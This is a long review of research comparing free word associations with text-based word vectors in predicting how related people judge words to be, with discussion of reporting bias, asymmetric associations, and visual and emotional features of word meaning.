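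The gap of .22 between word2vec and the walk overstates what associations add here, because the better of the two text models was only .09 behind the walk. With plain counts, text did slightly better than associations, at .65 against .62. Associations therefore had an advantage on this test only after the random walk, which the researchers did not run on the corpus counts. The data also carry less information than 300 independent ratings would, since the three shares in a set always add up to 1. The triads show that links several steps long help to predict judgments about barely related words, but not that people's responses contain more of these links than text does.

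### German, Spanish and Mandarin

Ten years later, Aeschbach and colleagues found a larger gap in German. Their best association vectors had an average correlation of .73, compared with .49 for fastText and .52 for BGE-M3. Their study had only about 150 responses per cue, a little over half as many as the English study. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the tests, text models and type of correlation all differ.

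The six sets of ratings are German versions of WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, two collections of relatedness ratings made in German, and two sets of ratings of 63 animals, one from younger adults and one from older adults. The advantage of associations varied considerably between sets. The average advantage could be higher or lower than the advantage for vocabulary in general, because two of the six sets cover only animals and the collection as a whole leans towards concrete nouns.

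Similar results exist for other languages. *The "Small World of Words" free association norms for Rioplatense Spanish* presents more than 3.6 million responses to over 13,000 cues from speakers in Argentina and Uruguay, and tests them against similarity judgments. Aeschbach and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with those for Rioplatense Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of English or of the English tests. However, the four projects share a method and some researchers, so any flaw in that method would affect them all.

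Of these comparisons, only the one with BGE-M3 involves a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It is weak evidence of the best that such networks can do, because BGE-M3 dates from 2024 and is far from the strongest current model. Aeschbach and colleagues also gave it each word on its own, without context.

Lake and Murphy used BERT, an early transformer from Google, to show how much context can matter. They took its vector for *bank* from several sentences and compared it with the vectors for *shore* and *ATM* in neutral sentences. In "She sees the bank", *bank* was closer to *ATM* (cosine .73) than to *shore* (.61). In "She swims toward the bank", the cosines were .51 for *ATM* and .74 for *shore*.

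People who rate word pairs don't get a sentence either, but they do see both words. Hill and colleagues left out sentences partly because the second word is usually enough to settle the meaning of the first. For example, someone who rates *bank* and *shore* will think of a river. A model that processes the two words separately can't use this context. Association vectors can't use it either, because a single row combines the money and river responses to *bank*, yet they still score higher. Unlike fixed vectors, a transformer could use the context if it received both words at once.

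Other results suggest that the vectors inside a transformer can be a poor guide to what it has learned. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better* compared several kinds of model on five word association tests. Older fixed vectors and language models that answered in words both agreed better with human norms than the vectors that BERT-like models compute for each occurrence of a word. These tests measured association, not rated relatedness. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) cites a study of English and Slovene in which random walks on associations generated by language models predicted human relatedness judgments nearly as well as walks on human associations.

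## Why text leaves out things that people know about words

*Yellow* is a very strong associate of *banana*, yet the two words occur together relatively seldom in text. De Deyne and colleagues use this example to explain why associations predict human judgments better than a corpus does. People speak and write mainly to tell others something new, so they mention what everyone already knows much less often than they would if they were listing what they know. Most bananas are yellow, so writers usually leave the colour out. A participant in a free association task has no reader to inform and can type *yellow* however obvious it is.

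The reasoning follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that speakers observe unstated rules of cooperation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Computer scientists call the resulting distortion in text reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme questioned the assumption, behind much work on extracting knowledge from text, that people mention actions and properties roughly as often as they occur in the world.

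Text probably gives facts the wrong relative weight more often than it omits them entirely. Writers can mention the colour of bananas less often than they notice it and still mention it more often than chance. Suppose that *yellow* makes up one in 5,000 words of an invented corpus but one in 500 of the words near *banana*. Its PPMI with *banana* is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3, so it still contributes to the vector for *banana*. Mentioning the colour less often changes how much *yellow* contributes compared with other words. For example, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana".

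### Black sheep, murders and dictionaries

Writers do mention a colour when it is unusual. "Black sheep" is also an idiom for a disreputable member of a family, so anyone who judged the colour of sheep by the words next to *sheep* in a corpus would overestimate how many are black. Free associations don't necessarily correct this, because people who know the idiom may well answer *sheep* with *black*. In *The Nature of Word Associations in Sentence Contexts*, Planchuelo, Buades-Sitjar and colleagues (2022) point out that English speakers commonly answer *stone* with *cold* because "stone cold" is a common expression. In Spanish, the words for *stone* and *cold* are not strong associates, but those for *metal* and *cold* are. Associations are therefore not a direct record of what things are like either. They may still predict people's judgments well, because the people making the judgments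 know the same idioms.

Text also over-reports newsworthy events. "People murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe", although everyone breathes and very few people murder. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this over-reporting is one reason language models are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than possible events from impossible ones.

Dictionaries and children's books deliberately state obvious facts because their readers may not know them yet. This fits the argument that writers leave out what their readers already know, but it also shows that such facts do get into print. These texts make up a small share of most corpora. De Deyne and colleagues included the Simple English Wikipedia, which they describe as presenting knowledge that the average person is likely to have. It supplied 18 million words, less than 1% of their corpus.

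### Measuring what people leave out

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected data on the colours people perceive in 521 common objects and compared them with the colours that texts mention and language models predict. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the inaccurate mix of colours in text than with the colours people perceive. Models that had also learned from images were less affected.

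Ordinary text doesn't show what the writer noticed but chose not to mention. Image captions are more useful for measuring omissions because the picture shows what was there to describe. Kamath and colleagues searched collections of captions for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the captions really described these things. They estimate that 0.1% of the roughly two billion web captions in LAION-2B describe where one thing is in relation to another, 0.1% use negation, 0.2% describe what comes before or after, and 1.7% give a number. By comparison, the word *black* alone appears in 3.2%.

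They then asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older caption collection, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to an earlier or later event. When people were asked to include these things, the counts rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for numbers and positions produced more of both but almost no mentions of earlier or later events. Requiring longer captions didn't help either, since people wrote more of what they already tended to mention.

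People could evidently supply this information when asked. Free association also elicits things people wouldn't otherwise write, but participants can still leave out facts they would readily confirm, because nobody asks about those specific facts.

More text of the same kind still mentions things in the same proportions. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions. On a test of whether one household object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another, versions of every size scored 26% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%, and people scored 100%. Counting improved with larger models and more data, but slowly. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall, which suggests that speakers of those languages omit the same things.

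The training data can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCLIP also differs in design from models that write answers. Several of those models had learned the skill by 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 98.5% of the position questions correctly, but only 46% of the negation questions. Google hasn't published the model's training data, so it's unclear whether it learned the skill from ordinary captions or from data collected for that purpose.

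Models even learn some obvious facts too well. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports tests in which five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had to count things in altered pictures, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models often miscounted, and adding the subject's name to the picture lowered their accuracy by another 2 to 6 percentage points. Their prior knowledge evidently interfered with their counting. Reporting bias had not kept them from learning how many stripes the logo has, or that chickens have two legs.

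Earlier language models judge the plausibility of common but unspoken facts better than older methods did, but they overestimate very rare ones, according to a summary of previous experiments in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021).

### How well text predicts associations

If writers leave out much of what people associate with words, text should predict associations only moderately well. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) tested this in *Topics in Semantic Representation* with 37,651 excerpts from American school and first-year college reading. After removing function words and rare words, they had about 4.2 million words. They compared three ways of predicting associations from the same table, which recorded how often each word occurred in each excerpt.

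The simplest method used the probability that a word occurs in the same excerpts as the cue. Latent semantic analysis, or LSA, used singular value decomposition to compress a table of how often each word occurs in each excerpt, then compared words by the cosine between their vectors. The topic model, which the researchers favoured, treats each excerpt as a mixture of topics. Each topic assigns probabilities to words, so a topic about space would give high probabilities to *planet* and *asteroid*. The model infers the topics without labels, based on which words occur in the same excerpts.

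For each of 4,471 cues from the University of South Florida norms, the researchers checked how highly each method ranked the most common human response among the other 4,470 words.

| Method | Ranked first | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence in the same excerpts | 10.2% of cues | 50.5 |
| Latent semantic analysis | 11.5% | 31 |
| Topic model | 16.2% | 18 |

Guessing would put the right word first for 0.02% of the cues, so all three methods found a good deal of information about associations in the text. The topic model found the most, with no more data than the others, but still missed the top response for five cues in six. Griffiths and colleagues note that for *rice*, both the topic model and LSA produced sensible, related words but not people's most common response. They suggest that the way people use a thing's name does not always reflect its most salient properties.

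Ten years later, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the test with word2vec and GloVe. They correlated the models' scores for cue-response pairs with the share of people who gave each response to the cue. The highest correlation was .27, from GloVe vectors trained on about 6 billion words. Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Lexical Norms*, cite this figure as evidence that associations reflect co-occurrence in language only weakly. They find the weak relationship unsurprising because people use language primarily to communicate.

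The figure makes text look worse than it is because it covers only pairs that people produced. It measures how well text separates strong associates from weak ones, not associates from unrelated words. The same GloVe vectors did much better at picking out associates from unrelated words, giving the most common human response a median rank of 11 among 3,951 candidates. The norms are also imprecise for rare responses, since an answer that two people gave could easily have come from one or four in another sample.

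This study also provides a rough test of the point about children's books. The skip-gram version of word2vec reached a correlation of .25 when trained on 8 million words of the school texts and .24 when trained on 3.9 billion words of Wikipedia, nearly 500 times as much text. On the ranking test, Wikipedia did slightly better, with a median rank of 21 compared with 26. The right kind of text can evidently make up for having much less of it. It is unclear whether the school texts did well because they state the obvious, since they may simply use more of the common words that occur in the norms.

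### Asteroid, belt and buckle

Griffiths and colleagues also objected that the cosine of two word vectors can't reproduce the asymmetry of human associations, because it is the same in both directions. People often answer *keg* with *beer* but rarely answer *beer* with *keg*. In 86% of the 45,063 associated pairs in the study, the response was at least ten times more likely in one direction than in the other.

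Chains of words cause another problem. *Asteroid* strongly suggests *belt*, and *belt* suggests *buckle*, but *asteroid* doesn't suggest *buckle*. Among vectors, the angle between *asteroid* and *buckle* can't be larger than the other two angles added together, a rule known as the triangle inequality. If the cosine is .9 for both *asteroid* and *belt* and *belt* and *buckle*, the rule for the cosine of a sum of angles gives

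cos(asteroid, buckle) ≥ .9 × .9 − √(1 − .9²) × √(1 − .9²) = .81 − .19 = .62

The vectors therefore have to make *asteroid* and *buckle* fairly similar. The problem arises only for very close pairs, because with two cosines of .7 the limit falls to .49 − .51 = −.02, which hardly restricts anything. In the LSA vectors, *buckle* was the 41st closest word to *asteroid*, ahead of *tail*, *impact* and *shower*. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge, however, that such cases are hard to find.

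The topic model avoids both problems because it calculates a probability instead of a distance:

P(response | cue) = Σ P(response | topic) × P(topic | cue)

The sum runs over all topics. Suppose there are only two equally common ones, space and clothing. *Belt* makes up 5% of the words in each, *asteroid* 2% of the words about space, and *buckle* 3% of the words about clothing. The cue *asteroid* can only come from the space topic, so the model gives *belt* a probability of .05 and *buckle* a probability of 0. The cue *belt* could come from either topic, so the model gives *buckle* ½ × .03 = .015 and *asteroid* ½ × .02 = .01. The model links *asteroid* to *belt* and *belt* to *buckle* without linking *asteroid* to *buckle*. It also makes *belt* five times as likely a response to *asteroid* as *asteroid* is to *belt*.

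That factor of five comes from the difference in frequency, since *belt* makes up 5% of all words in the example and *asteroid* 1%. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between the two directions in this model always equals the ratio between the overall probabilities of the two words. This explains why the topic model correctly predicted the stronger direction for 79.8% of the asymmetric pairs, only slightly more than the 79.4% predicted by the rule that people respond with the more frequent word. Any method that uses text has access to word frequencies, so asymmetry is a poor reason to prefer topics to vectors.

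Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, reply to the objection by separating what people have in memory from how they choose an answer. Vectors represent the memory, and a choice rule turns cosines into probabilities:

p(response | cue) = cos(cue, response) / Σ cos(cue, word)

The sum is over the words closest to the cue, which compete to be the response. In one set of text-based vectors, *baby* is the 22nd closest word to *stork*, while *stork* is only the 9,279th closest to *baby*. The cosine is the same in both directions, but *stork* has far more competition as a response to *baby* than the other way around.

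With this rule, two simple text methods predicted the direction of asymmetric pairs about as well as the topic model. LSA did no better than chance, which the researchers found puzzling. They picked the number of competitors that gave each method its best score, but they report that this choice made little difference.

Jones and colleagues doubt that associations can test the triangle inequality at all. Even if nobody answers *asteroid* with *buckle*, that doesn't show how dissimilar the two words are in memory. They looked only at triples of words in which people had produced all three links, and found that stronger first and second links tended to go with a stronger third (a correlation of .42). However, this selection excludes all pairs like *asteroid* and *buckle*, on which the objection rests.

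Nematzadeh and colleagues applied a similar choice rule to the newer vectors. With GloVe, the resulting asymmetries correlated .48 with the human ones, close to the topic model's .49, but with word2vec the correlation was at most .20. With either kind of vector, whenever two of the links among three words were strong, the third was more than negligible. A choice rule therefore handles asymmetry better than chains like *asteroid*, *belt* and *buckle*.

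These geometric limits can't explain why associations predict relatedness better than text does. In those comparisons, researchers used the cosine for both association-based and text-based vectors, so symmetry and the triangle inequality constrained both equally.

### Do people learn associations from text?

According to the law of association by contiguity, experiencing two things together links them in the mind. An older view applies this law to language and holds that people associate words because they have met them together. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *The Computation of Word Associations* (Rapp, 2002). For each of 100 cues from the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus, Rapp counted the words that appeared within 20 words of the cue in the British National Corpus, which contains 100 million words of writing and speech. A statistical test then ranked these words by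 how far their counts exceeded chance. The top-ranked word was the most common human response for 27 of the 100 cues, while an average participant gave the most common response for 28.

Rapp concludes that the method is well suited to predicting free associations. But a single participant is a low standard, because people's answers vary widely. Two groups of 100 people would probably agree on the most common response far more often than a single participant gives it.

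Some of Rapp's sample lists also seem to show reporting bias. People most often answer *green* with *grass*, while the top five words from the corpus are *red*, *blue*, *yellow*, *leaves* and *colour*. For *fruit*, people most often say *apple*, while the corpus list has *vegetable*, *juice*, *fresh*, *tree* and *salad*. Writers seldom need to say that grass is green or that an apple is a fruit. Some obvious associations do appear in the corpus lists, such as *sky*, the most common answer to *blue*, which ranks third.

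Even if co-occurrence in text closely matched human associations, that wouldn't show that people learn associations from text. People may write two words together because they already associate them, or both habits may come from something else, such as seeing the things together. *Graph-Theoretic Properties of Networks Based on Word Association Norms* (Gruenenfelder, Recchia and colleagues, 2015) adds that earlier studies of co-occurrence did not control for similarity of meaning. *Bee* and *honey* often occur together, *bee* and *wasp* occur in similar contexts, and many pairs do both. In the paper's comparison, neither direct co-occurrence nor similarity of context reproduced the overall pattern of links in the Florida norms. Co-occurrence gave networks with too few clusters of interconnected words, and similarity of context gave too many. A model that drew some responses from each source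 matched the pattern. Both sources came from text, so the result favours a broader version of the co-occurrence account over the simple one.

Planchuelo and colleagues examined how much writing and free association overlap. They showed 32 Spanish students cue words from a pool of 600 and asked them to write a sentence with each. The 2,081 usable sentences yielded 12,484 pairs of a cue and another content word from the same sentence. Only 13% of these pairs also occur in the largest Spanish collection of free associations.

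Most words that people write alongside a cue are therefore not ones they give as associations to it, partly because sentences need general-purpose words. One participant wrote that dance is a form of positive body expression, which paired *dance* with *be* and *form*. The figure also doesn't measure how many common associations would appear if people wrote enough sentences. Planchuelo and colleagues think their results support a role for co-occurrence, but suggest that words also occur together because they are already alike in emotional tone and concreteness.

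### Absent, rare or unextracted

When text-based vectors fail to reflect something people know, the information may be absent from the text because nobody has put it into words. It may be present but rare, like the colour of bananas in a corpus with few dictionaries or children's books. Or it may be common, but the method fails to extract it.

If information is absent from text, it has to come from another source, such as pictures or people's answers to questions. If it is rare, the remedy is more text, or text in which people had a reason to state it. If it is present but has not been extracted, a better method is enough, as when the topic model got more correct answers than LSA from the same school texts.

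It is hard to tell whether a method misses information because it is rare in text or because the method fails to extract it, since the number of examples needed depends on the method. If 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions describe a spatial relation, that is still about two million captions, which were not enough for OpenCLIP to learn these relations. A person needs only a few sentences to work out that ongchoi is a leafy green.

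The hardest claim to establish is that a fact is absent from a corpus. A program can search for "yellow banana", but even if it finds no matches, a sentence about ripening or a comparison with a lemon may imply that bananas are yellow. If word2vec fails to reflect a fact, this shows only that word2vec did not extract it from that corpus. The case for absence is stronger if better methods and larger, more varied collections of text also fail to produce the fact.

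## Sensory and emotional information in word associations

Researchers can test whether text-based vectors lack something that people know about words by adding the same features to text-based and association-based vectors and comparing how much closer each gets to people's judgments. Vectors that lack the added information should improve more than vectors that already contain it. For example, a model might put *banana* and *lemon* too far apart because writers seldom mention that both are yellow. Visual features taken from photographs of the two fruits would supply the missing colour, but they would add little to a model that already reflects it.

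This test works only if the features capture the missing information, people use that information in their judgments, and the model has room to improve. If the model's correlation with the human averages is already close to the limit set by the reliability of those averages, adding the information will barely raise the correlation, even if the model had none of that information before.

De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, ran the test with visual and emotional features. The visual features came from ResNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They averaged its internal response over at least 50 pictures of each thing, which gave 2,048 numbers per word. The emotional features were only nine ratings per word, made up of valence, arousal and dominance as rated by men, the same three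 as rated by women, and three more from another collection. *Rose*, for example, has a valence of 5.9 among men and 8.1 among women. The text-based vectors came from word2vec trained on the 2.16-billion-word corpus of the 2016 study, and the association-based vectors came from a random walk on the English SWOW data.

To combine two vectors, the researchers scaled both to length 1, multiplied the word vector by 1 − β and the feature vector by β, and joined them end to end. The cosine between two such joined vectors is a weighted average of the two original cosines:

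cos(joined) = [(1 − β)² × cos(word vectors) + β² × cos(features)] / [(1 − β)² + β²]

When β is 0, the features have no effect, and when it is 1, only the features count. For each model and each set of judgments, the researchers reported the β that fitted best. Because β could be 0, adding features could never lower the score, so very small gains may be due to chance.

### Three birds, three states of mind

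In the first study, people again chose the most related pair out of three words, but this time all three belonged to the same category. One set was *falcon*, *flamingo* and *penguin*. Knowing that all three are birds doesn't help people choose, so finer details such as their appearance should matter more. Forty native English speakers judged 100 sets of concrete words, and another forty judged 100 sets of abstract words, such as *bliss*, *madness* and *paranoia*.

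| Triads | Added features | Features alone | Text | Text + features | Associations | Associations + features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Vision | .67 | .64 | .75 | .76 | .81 |
| Concrete | Emotion | .21 | .64 | .68 | .76 | .78 |
| Abstract | Emotion | .51 | .62 | .74 | .82 | .82 |

Adding pictures to the text-based vectors makes them perform about as well on concrete words as the associations do without pictures. On abstract words, adding nine emotion ratings improves the text-based vectors considerably but doesn't improve the associations. The text-based vectors with emotion ratings still score .08 lower than the associations, so emotion explains only part of the gap.

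De Deyne and colleagues conclude that associations already reflect emotion and some visual information. An alternative explanation is that associations had less to gain because they started out better. The same features help a good model less than a poor one, even if both lack the information equally. For the best weighted sum of two predictors, the combined correlation R follows from

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

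where a is the word vectors' correlation with the judgments, b is the features' correlation with them, and c is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. The formula fits the triads only approximately, because the researchers also rescaled the scores within each triad, but it allows a rough estimate of c from the published results.

For the abstract triads, c is about .18 for text and .62 for associations. If associations had been as weakly related to emotional similarity as text is, adding the emotion ratings would have raised their score from .82 to about .90. The judgments had a reliability of .90, so there was room for such a gain. It did not occur, which is good evidence that associations already carry the emotional information these judgments depend on.

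The visual result is less convincing. For the concrete triads, c is nearly the same for text (about .53) and associations (about .58). If associations had been no more visual than text, adding pictures would still have raised their score to about .82, compared with the actual .81. The two gains therefore differ mostly because the associations scored higher to begin with. The researchers' usual setting for the random walk also lowered the associations' score. Giving much less weight to long chains raised their score on concrete triads from .76 to .80 without any pictures, so the gain of .05 is probably an overestimate.

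### Existing ratings of word pairs

The second study repeated the test on published ratings of word pairs. Besides MEN, MTURK-771 and SimLex-999, it used SimVerb-3500, a set of verb pairs rated for strict similarity, and the Silberer set, in which people rated pairs of concrete nouns for similarity in both meaning and appearance.

| Pairs | Number | Added features | Text | Text + features | Associations | Associations + features |
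|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 942 | Vision | .79 | .82 | .79 | .81 |
| MTURK-771 | 260 | Vision | .67 | .71 | .74 | .75 |
| SimLex-999 | 300 | Vision | .43 | .56 | .72 | .73 |
| Silberer, meaning | 5,799 | Vision | .73 | .82 | .84 | .87 |
| Silberer, appearance | 5,777 | Vision | .59 | .75 | .73 | .79 |
| Silberer, same category, meaning | 1,086 | Vision | .46 | .61 | .64 | .68 |
| Silberer, same category, appearance | 1,086 | Vision | .35 | .68 | .52 | .69 |
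| MTURK-771, abstract | 121 | Emotion | .67 | .70 | .77 | .78 |
| SimLex-999, abstract | 336 | Emotion | .43 | .64 | .67 | .74 |
| SimVerb-3500, abstract | 1,466 | Emotion | .28 | .47 | .65 | .69 |

Associations have no advantage on MEN, where both kinds of vector score .79, or on the 1,981 MEN pairs with emotion ratings, where both score .80. Associations led by .87 to .79 in the 2016 comparison, but it used rank correlations rather than ordinary ones, which may account for some of the change. MEN's pairs were also chosen with the help of text-based vectors, including some pairs that the vectors placed very close together and some that they placed far apart, which probably makes the test easier for text.

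MEN also pairs things of very different kinds, and De Deyne and colleagues argue that comparing them requires little visual knowledge. The Silberer ratings support this argument, since keeping only pairs from the same category, such as *dove* and *pigeon*, and dropping pairs like *dove* and *butterfly* lowered the score for meaning from .73 to .46 for text and from .84 to .64 for associations.

Associations lack some visual detail. Picture features alone scored .67 against people's judgments of how alike two things of the same category look, while associations scored .52. Adding picture features to the associations raised the score by .17. Someone may answer *dove* with *white* and *peace*, but few people would describe the shape of its head.

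Emotion ratings added almost nothing on MEN or the Silberer set, which consist mainly of concrete words, but they greatly improved the text-based vectors on the abstract pairs of SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Adding the ratings to the associations also helped a little on these pairs, so associations don't contain all the information in the ratings. The ratings hardly helped on MTURK-771, perhaps because most of its words are emotionally neutral. About 92% of them fall in the middle half of the valence range, compared with 65% for SimLex-999 and 45% for SimVerb-3500.

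On abstract pairs, the nine ratings alone outperformed the text-based vectors, scoring .51 against .43 on SimLex-999 and .40 against .28 on SimVerb-3500. The paper's discussion claims this advantage for both studies, but on the abstract triads the text-based vectors did better, scoring .62 against .51.

Some of the gain may come from opposites such as *smart* and *dumb*, which text-based vectors tend to place too close together. Emotion ratings help to separate the two words because they differ sharply in valence.

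Rotaru and Vigliocco (2019) got more mixed results in *Modelling semantics by integrating linguistic, visual and affective information*. They combined GloVe vectors with picture features and with vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emojis go with a text. They tried ten weights for each kind of feature and didn't report only the best mixture. Picture features significantly improved the fit only on the Silberer set, and emotion features only on SimVerb-3500. Both kinds of feature made the predictions for MEN worse when their weights were large. Their statistical test was less sensitive than that of De Deyne and colleagues, which may be why fewer of the gains were significant. They didn't test associations.

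### Rare in text, or missing from the vectors?

Adding pictures helps less when a model has been trained on more text. De Deyne and colleagues repeated the triad test with GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion and on 840 billion words. On concrete triads, the larger version did better than both the smaller one and word2vec, and adding pictures improved it by .06, compared with .13 for the smaller version. This suggests that text does contain information about what things look like, but only rarely.

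The abstract triads showed no such improvement. GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words did worse on them than word2vec trained on 2.16 billion. Adding emotion ratings still improved the larger GloVe version's performance by .17, almost as much as the .18 for the smaller version. One explanation is that writing leaves out the emotional information people use. But the two GloVe versions differ in more than size, because one learned from Wikipedia and newswire and the other from web pages.

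The information may also be present in the vectors but have little influence on the cosine. The cosine uses all the numbers in a vector, whereas a probe can pick out the few that matter for one property. Probes can predict valence from text-based vectors fairly well. Information about appearance may be partly hidden in the same way. *Images of the unseen* describes a model that predicts picture features from text-based vectors, which would be impossible if the vectors held no visual information. DeepMoji's success with verbs suggests that text can also supply emotional information that GloVe doesn't bring out, although emojis express feelings more directly than most writing does.

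### Do feelings give abstract words their meaning?

Abstract words such as *freedom* are a problem for theories that base meaning on bodily experience, because nobody can see or touch what they refer to. In *Toward a theory of semantic representation* (2009), Vigliocco, Meteyard and colleagues proposed that every concept combines experience with knowledge of how words are used, and that experience includes emotion as well as sensation and movement. Concrete concepts, in their theory, depend more on sensation and movement, and abstract ones more on emotion and language. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* gives the example of a child who first links *love* to the feeling of being cuddled.

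People usually recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones. *The representation of abstract words* (Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues, 2011) reports the opposite for 40 words of each kind, matched for familiarity, length, how easily people can picture them and how easily they can think of a context for them. Fifty-eight people decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words, and took 568 milliseconds for the abstract words and 590 for the concrete ones.

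Emotion seems to explain this reversal. Abstract words had no advantage in a second experiment with 774 emotionally neutral words. In a third experiment, with words spanning the full range of valence, the advantage appeared when the analysis left out valence and arousal and disappeared when it included them. Kousta and colleagues also found that people learn strongly positive or negative abstract words earlier than neutral ones, although valence explained less than 8% of the variation in the age at which people said they had learned the words.

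Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, doubts that the theory holds for abstract concepts in general. In ratings from ten languages, strongly positive and strongly negative words tend to be more abstract, except in Mandarin and Cantonese. The pattern is weak, with valence and language together explaining about 13% of the variation in concreteness. Winter argues that it describes only a small subset of abstract concepts, and finds that concrete concepts are more emotional than abstract ones when abstractness is measured without concreteness ratings. Other researchers have found that emotion speeds up the recognition of concrete words but not abstract ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

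Goriachun, Strijkers and colleagues report that valence helped people categorise abstract words in English and French only when the task required them to judge valence (*The role of social and emotional experience in representing abstract words*).

The people who judged the abstract triads were told to consider only the words' meaning, but emotion ratings still predicted many of their choices. This supports the claim that emotional similarity affects how people relate abstract words, at least when the words carry some feeling, which most of those in MTURK-771 don't. It doesn't show where the feeling comes from, since someone may think well of *democracy* because of what they have read about it.

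Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018), in *The Emotions of Abstract Words*, conclude that the emotional content of abstract words could come from language, as a by-product of the words they appear with in text. They asked 60 Italian speakers to list nouns connected with basic emotions, and added names and synonyms of the emotions to the list. Using text-based vectors, they then measured how close 417 other nouns were to the words for joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and trust. Abstract nouns were closer to these emotion words than concrete nouns were, and so were the words that typically occur near them. *Pollution*, for example, may get its unpleasantness partly from appearing near words such as *danger*, *sick* and *harm*.

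Lenci and colleagues' score adds up a word's closeness to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so it measures how emotional the word is but not its valence. The result is therefore compatible with the large gains that text-based vectors made from emotion ratings. Lenci and colleagues also allow that children may learn the emotional side of their first abstract words by recognising feelings in other people.

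### Language as a shortcut to perception

The psychologist Max Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis holds more broadly that language has come to encode relations in the world, including those that people perceive, so its statistics can often stand in for perception. *Neurological Evidence Linguistic Processes Precede Perceptual Simulation in Conceptual Processing* describes the finding that people read *sky* and *ground* faster when *sky* appears above *ground* on the screen. Many psychologists take this as a sign that readers picture the scene. *Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition* (2011) instead attributes such findings to how words are distributed in language. For example, writers may usually mention the higher thing first.

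*A test of the symbol interdependency hypothesis* explains that perception is still needed to refine the quick approximation that language provides. This fits the results for concrete words quite well. Text does as well as associations on MEN, where a rough idea of each thing is enough, but does badly when people compare how two birds or two tools look. A stronger version of the hypothesis, in which text already encodes everything the senses provide, is hard to reconcile with the gains from pictures.

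According to *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, brain studies have found that both sighted people and people blind from birth have colour knowledge derived from language. Sighted people also have colour knowledge derived from seeing. They could associate *banana* with *yellow* from either source, so the association's presence in the norms doesn't prove that participants recalled what a banana looks like.

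### Emotion and word use in the brain

Liuzzi, Meersmans and colleagues (2023), in *Independency of Coding for Affective Similarities and for Word Co-occurrences*, looked for both kinds of information in brain activity. Twenty-two people read and heard 66 Dutch nouns in a scanner, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative nouns. For each small region of the cortex, the researchers measured how similar the activity was for every pair of nouns. They correlated these similarities with the nouns' similarity in emotion ratings, word2vec vectors and SWOW associations.

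Emotional similarity correlated only .065 with similarity in the text-based vectors, but .310 with similarity in associations. These figures are close to what the formula above implies for the abstract pairs of SimLex-999, about .09 for text and .32 for associations. The .310 correlation may be too high because some of the emotion ratings were themselves estimated from associations, which an earlier study had used to extend ratings from 4,300 words to 14,000.

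Text-based and emotional similarity both matched activity around the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain in an area important for language. Each match remained when the researchers controlled for the other, which suggests that this region codes the two kinds of information separately. The match with emotion was stronger and extended well beyond the region. When the researchers controlled for associations instead, the match with text disappeared, but the match with emotion remained. Associations therefore explained all of the match between text-based vectors and brain activity, but only part of the match between emotion ratings and brain activity.

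The correlations with brain activity were tiny, about .03 on average even where they were strongest, as is common when researchers compare activity patterns for single words. Liuzzi and colleagues caution that such results depend on the choice of words. They chose words that differed in valence and did not fall into obvious categories, which favours emotion over other aspects of meaning.

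## Predicting whether people find a word good, exciting or powerful

Adding emotion ratings to association-based vectors didn't improve their score on sets of three abstract words, which suggests that the vectors already reflect how people feel about those words. Researchers can test this more directly by trying to predict the ratings from the vectors. They can do the same for ratings that have little to do with feeling, such as how concrete a word is or how early people learn it.

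### Osgood's three dimensions

The usual emotion ratings go back to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who published *The Measurement of Meaning* with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum in 1957. They asked people to rate words on many scales between opposites, such as *soft* to *hard* and *ugly* to *beautiful*, and called the method the semantic differential. The scales overlapped a good deal; for example, people also tend to call soft things kind. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated scales, they found three: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

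According to Vankrunkelsven and colleagues, evaluation explained 16% to 34% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the analysis, while potency explained 7% to 8% and activity 5% to 6%. Together the three explained about 28% to 48%, which is a lot for three factors but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. These shares also depend on which scales the questionnaire uses. Evaluation explains more of the variation when many of the scales are pairs like *kind* and *cruel* than when they are about size and colour.

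Researchers have found Osgood's dimensions in dozens of cultures. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found them again in a recent American survey, using ratings of 301 words on 28 scales. The first dimension ran from *fraud* and *thief* to *graceful* and *peace*, the second from *lazy* and *soft* to *sword* and *army*, and the third from *chair* and *box* to *tornado* and *puppies*.

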